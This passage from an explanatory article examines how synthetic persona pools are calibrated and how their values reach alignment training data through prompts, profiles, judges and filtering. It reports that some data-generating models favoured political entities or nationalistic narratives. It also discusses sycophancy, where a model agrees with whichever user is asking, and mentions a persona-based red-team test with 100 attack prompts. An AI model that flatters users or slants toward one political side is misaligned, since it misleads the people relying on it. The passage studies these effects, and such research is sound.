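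|---|---|---|
| Stories from Bluesky posts | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Invented stories | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Human baseline | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Using real Bluesky posts instead of invented stories helped on one survey wave and made almost no difference on the other, and both sets were about five times as far from the respondents as the human baseline. The clearer benefit is consistency. A model acting as judge found contradictions in 18% of the Bluesky stories and 63% of the invented ones. For example, one invented narrator remembers *Mary Poppins* (1964) and *The Lion King* (1994) coming out around the same time. The judge agreed with human annotators only 69% of the time.

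Neither Bluesky's users nor Reddit's are representative of the public, and the matching depends on a model guessing each narrator's age or income. If the model guesses from stereotypes, such as assuming that people who write about church are old, the older personas will be the churchgoing ones.

#### Published findings

A second source is decades of social-science research on which traits go with which opinions. *MetaPersona* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to extract variables and the links between them from the titles and abstracts of 11,638 studies. For a given topic, it retrieves the 20 most relevant studies and picks three psychological traits that link demographics to the outcome. For belief in fake news, one of these traits is the habit of reflecting before answering.

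The software then draws demographics from whole records, such as those of the American Community Survey. Finally, it uses a Gaussian copula to draw each person's traits jointly, given their demographics. A Gaussian copula gives each variable its own distribution while fixing how strongly the variables move together.

This looks like the missing link between census data and values, but its numbers are less reliable than the 11,638 studies suggest. Ye and colleagues took from the literature which traits matter and the direction of their effects. Most abstracts don't report how strong an effect is, so they had the language model estimate that, along with the general shape of each trait's distribution.

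They tested the personas against real respondents, and every method received those respondents' demographics. The table gives the Wasserstein distance to the real answers for two of the three topics. Lower is better, and the two topics use different scales.

| Topic and method | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake headlines, demographics only | 0.248 | 0.153 | 0.225 |
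| Spotting fake headlines, traits from the literature | 0.118 | 0.065 | 0.045 |
| Reducing income differences, demographics only | 0.583 | 0.416 | 0.630 |
| Reducing income differences, traits from the literature | 0.642 | 0.524 | 0.364 |

The traits helped greatly with judging fake headlines, which is partly a skill. On whether government should reduce income differences, the topic closest to a value, the traits made two models worse and one better. With GPT-5.2, they also left the link between education and support for redistribution too strong. The correlation was 0.123 among these personas, compared with 0.043 among the respondents and 0.107 among personas with demographics alone.

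#### Survey respondents

The most direct way is to base each persona on one person who has answered questions about values. *German General Social Survey Personas* (Rupprecht, Fröhling and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection, first released as German General Personas, with one persona for each of the 5,246 people who took part in Germany's general social survey in 2023. Each persona combines a fixed set of demographics with that person's answers on other topics. The persona of an older woman in an East German city who wants unrestricted immigration keeps that combination because a real woman gave those answers.

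To decide which answers to include, the researchers trained a statistical model for each of 406 survey variables to predict it from all the others, then ranked the variables by how useful they were as predictors. Opinion on workers immigrating from outside the EU came first, and willingness to voice political opinions second.

The survey splits its questionnaire, so no respondent answered every question. Only 821 personas have all of the top eight answers, and none has all of the top 16. A model turned the structured records into prose, and the researchers found errors, such as a misread double negative, in 11 of the 80 texts they checked. The researchers report that language models given these personas predicted the survey's answer distributions better than conventional classifiers did, particularly when the classifiers had little training data.

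Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that the best persona attributes depend on the question. They cite a study in which a person's three most relevant past opinions predicted a new one as well as demographics, ideology and 16 randomly chosen opinions combined. They also expect personas to help most where people disagree. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, the model usually gives that answer by default, and adding details about a person can only move the model away from it.

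Developers of alignment data can seldom choose attributes for each question, because one persona has to serve for thousands of prompts. A general ranking like the German one is more practical for them. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* describes a lighter option, which adds a few departures from the expected pattern to an ordinary demographic profile. One example is a strong Democrat in his thirties who is more conservative than his political allies on climate policy and taxes but more liberal on regulating banks. These departures are meant to restore the disagreement within groups that personas tend to lose.

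There is one controlled test of whether survey answers make better alignment data than invented personas. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) generated preference data for India twice, with the same pipeline and number of examples, once from Indian respondents' answers to a values survey and once from Persona Hub's web-derived personas. It then trained a model on each dataset and measured how far the model's answers to everyday dilemmas were from India's scores on nine cultural dimensions. The survey-based data reduced this error by 18.1% and the Persona Hub data by 7.0%.

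Real answers therefore gave about two and a half times the improvement. But Persona Hub isn't designed to represent India, so the test doesn't show how a census-calibrated Indian pool would have done. The cultural scores also come from middle managers, who are not typical Indians. Repeating the experiment with NVIDIA's Indian personas as a third source would be simple and more informative for developers than any questionnaire score.

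### Matching both at once

A developer might want a pool that answers like real people and also has the right ages and regions. The obvious approach is to select personas by their answers and then rake the result back to census shares. Weights have a price, though, because a pool in which a few personas count many times over carries less information than its size suggests. Pollsters measure this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision:

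effective size = (Σ w)² ÷ Σ w²

Suppose 5% of the personas in a selected pool of 5,000 are over 65, but the country's share is 20%. Each older persona then needs a weight of 4 and everyone else about 0.84, which lowers the pool's effective size to about 3,400. If two more unrelated attributes were equally lopsided, it would fall to about 1,560. By comparison, the mild weights that Song and Hong used on NVIDIA's Korean pool reduced its effective size by about 0.2%.

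Weighting doesn't add older personas either. There are still 250, so the share of them who answer yes to a question has a margin of error of about 6 points, and each one now appears four times as often in the generated data. Writing new personas would fix that, but if they have to come from social media, the developer needs older people who post.

Raking also disturbs the match in answers that selection produced. Suppose the pool averages 3.40 on a trait, the same as the human average, and its older personas average 3.9. Raising the older share from 5% to 20% then moves the pool's average to 3.48. That 0.08 shift is larger than the 0.06 improvement in Wasserstein distance that selection achieved with Qwen. The developer can avoid the shift by raking on the answers too, treating bands of each trait as extra marginals, but every added target makes the weights more uneven. If no weights satisfy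 all the targets, raking does not converge.

A developer can avoid most of this by reversing the order, starting from a large census-calibrated pool and then selecting personas by their answers within each cell. Keeping the same fraction from every cell preserves the census shares. Each cell needs its own target distribution of human answers, however, because fitting young and old personas to the same national distribution would remove the differences between groups that make demographic calibration useful.

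Matching personas to answers requires real people's answers broken down by demographic cell, and most surveys are only large enough for coarse cells, such as sex by three age bands. A developer who has such a survey should probably match personas to the answers within those cells and rely on the persona pool for finer census detail.

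## How personas enter alignment data and which values travel with them

A persona's values can affect a model only through the text the model trains on, and personas enter that text in three ways. A language model can play the persona and write a user's request. A developer can give the assistant the persona as a profile, often in a system message, and ask for a response that suits it. Or a language model can play the persona and judge which of two responses is better.

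These uses differ in how much of the persona reaches the training target, the part of each example that the model learns to produce. When a model learns by imitating example responses (supervised fine-tuning), training usually minimises

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log P(token t of the response | prompt, earlier tokens of the response)

where n is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the response. The prompt appears only to the right of the bar, so training teaches the model what to write after reading a prompt and doesn't teach it to write the prompt.

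Suppose Frank Miller, the retired electrician from Pittsburgh, asks for a 100-word letter opposing a new bike lane, and a graduate student asks for one supporting it. A good response to either makes the requested case, so a model trained on both gets practice at arguing each side. If Frank instead asks whether the bike lane is a waste of money, the model that writes the response determines whether it agrees with him, disagrees or sets out the costs.

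### The persona as the user

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on its open models of that name, describes one such dataset. The developers reused the Tülu 3 recipe for persona-based prompts but took their personas from NVIDIA's US pool. The prompts called for text that meets constraints a program can check. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote the responses, and the developers kept only those that passed the checks. This left 223,123 records for the smaller model and 220,530 for the larger one, just under a tenth of each training mixture.

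NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a similar method in which a language model plays the user for one or more turns. NVIDIA reports going further with Nemotron 3 Super, giving the model that plays the user a persona and a set of software tools. This model invents a task that fits both, and a second model, playing the assistant, tries to complete it.

| Data | What the persona shapes | Who writes the responses | What a response must pass |
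|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, instruction following | The prompt | QwQ-32B | A program that checks each constraint |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, instruction following | The user's side of the conversation | GPT-OSS-120B and two Qwen3 models | The same kind of program on every turn, then a judge model |
| Nemotron 3 Super, tool use | The user's task and replies | DeepSeek-V3.2 or GLM-4.7 | Fixed rules and a judge model |

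None of these checks concerns the persona's opinions. In this data, personas mostly change the topic and phrasing of what the model reads.

The same is largely true of safety data. NVIDIA uses personas to write requests that a model should refuse, reasoning that refusals learned from many kinds of user will generalise better than refusals learned from obviously suspicious wording. NVIDIA's policy determines the answer, whichever persona is asking. For example, the Nano model learns to respond to prompts about self-harm by suggesting a helpline. It is unclear how much of Nano's safety data involves personas. Greco and colleagues state that its recipe uses them for both safety and general chat, but *Nemotron 3 Nano* mentions only existing collections of prompts and real conversations when describing those two kinds of data.

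#### The response writer's values

NVIDIA and the Allen Institute both had to filter political content out of the responses. In internal audits, NVIDIA found that some of the models generating its data occasionally favored particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. It now deletes examples that contain phrases such as "our nation/party" and "our values". For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute removed responses whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values.

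Those values came from the models that wrote the responses, not from the personas or census tables. A phrase search will catch open declarations of loyalty but miss a model that leans slightly towards one side whenever someone like Frank asks about public spending, because such a lean has no telltale wording.

#### How a user's opinions can get through

A persona's opinions can still reach the response if the model writing the response defers to the user. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, and *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) traces it through the stages of Olmo 3's training. Suppose the response writer agrees with Frank that the bike lane is a waste and with the student that it isn't. The two examples contradict each other on bike lanes, but both show an assistant agreeing with the user. A model trained on many such pairs would learn to agree with users,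 even if no persona in the pool holds that value.

Some developers also let the persona shape the responses directly. For its Japanese model, NVIDIA describes "prompts and assistant responses anchored to Japanese-grounded personas". If the model that wrote the responses saw the persona's description, whatever it associates with a fisherman in Hokkaido or an office worker in Osaka could have entered the training responses. NVIDIA doesn't explain how the anchoring worked.

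### The persona as a profile

When the assistant must suit a persona, the target deliberately includes the persona's supposed values. In the preference data that Castricato and colleagues built for *PERSONA*, for example, GPT-4 rewrites its own plain answers to suit each persona.

The questions come from PRISM, a collection of conversations between language models and real people around the world. Castricato and colleagues removed messages that had no question mark or fewer than five words. They then had GPT-4 discard questions on which it expected little disagreement, which left 3,868 of the original 8,011. Each of the 1,586 personas received 200 of them, with one pair of answers per question, and 1,586 × 200 gives the dataset's 317,200 pairs. Half are for training and half for testing. (The paper's conclusion mentions 1,000 training personas and 568 test personas, which add up to 1,568,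 so two digits have probably changed places.)

Castricato and colleagues assigned questions to personas at random. If they had given personas the topics that similar people raise in real life, a model might have learned to associate a topic with the group that raises it most often and to adopt that group's opinions. Random assignment avoids this, but it also makes a ten-year-old Californian girl in their pool as likely to get a political question as a 73-year-old retired manager. GPT-4 then has to predict what she would like to hear about it.

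What a model learns from such pairs depends on whether the prompt includes the profile. If it does, the model learns to match its answers to a description, which has no effect until somebody supplies one. If the developer leaves the profile out, the model has to fit every persona with one answer, so opposing opinions tend to cancel and leave whatever the rewrites have in common, such as a more personal tone.

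#### Age drops out

Castricato and colleagues also tested how well models could personalise their answers. A model that didn't know who was asking succeeded only about 5% of the time, as scored by the judge model. Models did best when asked to summarise the relevant parts of the persona before answering.

They then found that the summaries left out age and lifestyle most often, and that different models dropped much the same attributes. Age is among the attributes that census calibration matches best, so a pool can have a perfect age distribution that barely affects the answers. This may be right for many questions, since a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old can reasonably get the same advice about a quarrel with a neighbour. But a developer who calibrates a pool should check whether the calibrated attributes affect the answers.

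### The persona as a judge

A judge's values enter the training target most directly, because the judge decides which response counts as better. In *PERSONA*, Castricato and colleagues mostly skipped the judging and labelled every rewrite as the preferred answer. When they had a model play the persona and choose, it picked the rewrite 96% of the time. GPT-4 wrote both answers and was also the evaluator, so the 96% mainly shows that GPT-4 is consistent in what it treats as a persona's preferences.

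They did involve people in a separate test. Eighty online participants each imitated one of 20 personas on ten questions, and the researchers compared their choices with the models' choices for the same personas. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

GPT-4's kappa values were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. If both options are equally popular, chance agreement is 50%, and a kappa of 0.7 means the person and the model chose the same answer 85% of the time. The paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-4 or two of the other models did best.

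That is good agreement, but a participant who plays a retired manager born in the Philippines relies on general impressions of such people, and so does GPT-4. If both draw on the same stereotype, kappa will be high whether or not the stereotype is true. Testing the labels would have required asking older Filipino Americans which answers they prefer.

#### How votes become a score

The proportions in a pool matter most when personas act as judges. Many developers turn preference labels into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the chance that people prefer response A to response B at

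P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r is a response's score. If a share s of the labels favours A, and the model doesn't know who gave which label, the best-fitting gap between the scores is log(s/(1 − s)).

In the invented country, 46% of adults want a higher state pension. With accurate labels, a response in favour of the increase scores 0.16 below one against it. If distorted answers raise support among the personas to 55%, the favourable response scores 0.20 above. An assistant that always gives the higher-scoring response would therefore switch sides because of a nine-point error. Even with accurate labels, it would never give the response that the 46% support. Castricato and colleagues raise the same concern about training methods that assume one "representative" user, because these can reinforce majority opinions.

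Preference data can include persona-based prompts without recording the personas' preferences. About 11% of the 200,000 prompts in Olmo 3's preference data come from Tülu 3's persona-based sets. For each prompt, the developers labelled the answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as better than the answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter one, so the labels reward ability and don't reflect any persona's judgment.

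### What filters do to small groups

Developers usually generate more records than they need and keep the ones that pass their checks. These checks can reject most candidates. Greco and colleagues report that an NVIDIA pipeline for database queries kept 96,500 of 300,000 candidates, or 32%. Another turned 50,000 starting points into about 7,000 usable search sessions.

If a group makes up a share s of the candidates, its records pass with probability a, and everyone else's pass with probability b, then

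share after filtering = s × a ÷ (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

A small group's share stays the same on average when a and b are equal, and falls by about half when a is half of b. The table applies the 32% pass rate to a pool of 5,000 personas with one record each.

| | A 1% group | A 0.1% group |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number in the pool | 50 | 5 |
| Left if everyone's records pass at 32% | 16 | 1.6 |
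| Left if the group's records pass at 16% | 8 | 0.8 |
| Chance that none are left, at 32% | Almost zero | 20% |
| Chance that none are left, at 16% | 0.03% | 45% |

Even before filtering, a random draw of 5,000 has a one-in-eight chance of including two or fewer members of the smaller group. A developer can generate more candidates until 5,000 records have passed, which restores the expected counts if the filter passes every group at the same rate. If it passes these two groups less often, the finished set still has about 25 records from the larger group instead of 50, and two or three from the smaller one instead of five.

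Several checks in these pipelines could treat groups differently:

- For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA keeps an instruction-following conversation only if every turn passes. If one group's turns pass 80% of the time and everyone else's pass 90% of the time, 51% of the group's three-turn conversations survive, compared with 73% of the rest. A 1% group shrinks to 0.7%.
- For some of Nemotron 3 Super's customer-service data, NVIDIA simulates each scenario 16 times and drops it if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. If the assistant succeeds only 5% of the time with a certain kind of customer, it fails all 16 attempts, and the scenario disappears, 44% of the time.
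- The search for "our values" would delete a letter that the assistant wrote for a church newsletter or a family firm if the letter used those words.
- The rule that *PERSONA* questions need a question mark and at least five words removes people who write tersely.

These are inferences from the rules, since you can't tell from a total such as Olmo 3's 220,530 records which personas' records failed. Greco and colleagues warn that filters can remove rare and dialect-specific cases. They advise developers to rebalance by changing the starting data and the sampler, because prompting a model for more variety is less reliable. They also suggest building constraints into the sampler so that it never draws an impossible record, leaving less to filter out. In NVIDIA's software, the persona's attributes can stay attached to each record as ordinary columns, so developers can easily compare the mix before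 and after filtering.

### Proportions or coverage

Matching a persona pool to the population's proportions can leave a group that makes up 0.1% of the population with five personas. NVIDIA argues that pools should match those proportions, while Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind prefer what they call *support coverage*, which means covering the full range of possible people.

The researchers built a program that writes personas on demand, rather than a fixed pool of personas. The program receives a setting, such as customers of food delivery apps in London, and a list of dimensions on which people should differ. A language model first sketches the whole group, placing each person on every dimension, and then expands each sketch separately. The researchers improved the program with AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly has a language model rewrite code and keeps the best-scoring versions.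 A version scored well if its 25 personas gave widely spread answers to questionnaires.

They then gave a Big Five questionnaire to 100 personas from each of several methods and compared the answers with those of 1,000 real people.

| Source of personas | Share of the human range covered | Mismatch with human proportions (KL divergence, 0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 62.9% | 0.99 |
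| Program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to maximise diversity | 54.1% | 2.16 |
| Nemotron-Personas | 51.5% | 3.00 |
| A name and nothing else | 28.1% | 5.03 |

The evolved program was optimized only for coverage, yet it also came closest to the human proportions. Paglieri and colleagues attribute this to language models' tendency to make simulated people agreeable and stereotypical. If a pool's answers bunch together, spreading them out moves them closer to real people's answers.

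The comparison favours the program. The program takes the dimensions to vary as an input, presumably including the five traits here, while Nemotron-Personas is a fixed set that wasn't designed for this questionnaire. The questionnaire wasn't one of the training tasks, but the researchers showed it, as one of four examples, to the model that wrote those tasks. The comparison also used the first Nemotron release, which has 100,000 records, and census calibration doesn't cover personality. So the result is strong evidence that NVIDIA's personas answer too much alike, but weak evidence about whether matching the census is worthwhile.

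Paglieri and colleagues also put personas in a scene where a distracted driver has badly damaged their car. Personas from the older methods stayed polite and cooperative, while the evolved ones ranged from calm to openly angry. NVIDIA says that when a persona plays a user, its frustration follows from its attributes. An assistant that practises only on patient customers is poorly prepared for impatient ones.

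#### Can a developer have both?

Paglieri and colleagues propose resampling a full-coverage pool to match a population. This works only if the developer knows the target, which the census supplies for age and region but not for opinions. The pool must also cover the full human range, because reweighting cannot add the 37% that even the best program missed.

Weighting also reduces precision. If half of a 5,000-persona coverage pool holds rare positions that only 5% of people hold, restoring the real proportions requires a weight of 0.1 for each of those personas and 1.9 for each of the others. The effective sample size then falls to about 2,760.

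Developers can also select members of a small group from a census-calibrated pool. A pool of a million records contains about 1,000 members of a group that makes up 0.1% of the population. Greco and colleagues list this kind of targeting as a benefit of NVIDIA's pools. It works only for groups that the records identify, so a developer can find retired fishermen but not people who distrust all doctors.

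The choice should depend on what the personas do. Coverage seems better for personas that write requests, especially for safety data, because extra practice with rare users does little harm and an assistant's worst failures may involve them. For personas that vote on responses, population proportions should be better, because extra members of a rare group add extra votes. In the pension example, a coverage pool with equal numbers on each side would turn the 46% into 50% and remove the gap between the two scores. A developer can also use coverage for generation and weight the votes by population share, which keeps rare groups in the data without overcounting them.

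### What developers have measured in the trained models

Most published results for persona-based training data concern skills. The Olmo 3 developers compared a model trained on a small base mixture with one trained on the same mixture plus persona-based instruction data. With the added data, the score on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, rose from 35.7 to 70.4, and the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, rose from 52.4 to 64.1. One coding score fell from 35.4 to 25.0. The nine benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, maths, code, chat quality and instruction following. As with Tülu 3, the experiment adds a whole dataset, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the personas.

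Greco and colleagues report similar results from other companies. The Japanese firm NTT DATA used NVIDIA's Japanese personas to expand 450 legal examples into more than 138,000, and its model's accuracy on questions rose from 15.3% to 79.3%. Another Japanese company, APTO, used personas of elderly people to attack a model with 100 prompts. Six attacks succeeded before safety training and none did afterwards. That is encouraging for older users, though zero successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

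None of these numbers measures whose values a model expresses, but *PLURAL*, the Indian experiment described in the previous section, measured something close to that. Even its data from Persona Hub moved a model slightly towards India's cultural scores. Values can evidently pass from preference data into a model, even when the personas behind the data weren't designed to represent the country.

The effect of using personas only to write prompts is harder to determine. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* compares training stages in the relevant models, but persona-based records make up only a tenth of Olmo 3's fine-tuning mixture, and comparing whole stages can't separate their effect from that of the other data.

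Anyone who can fine-tune a small model can test directly how much the persona pool affects the model's values. The test would train three copies on the same prompt templates, one with a census-calibrated pool, one with the same pool after its attributes are shuffled, and one with no personas. It would then repeat the training with responses written by a different model and give every copy the World Values Survey. If the personas only ask the questions, changing the response writer would probably change the survey answers much more than changing the pool.
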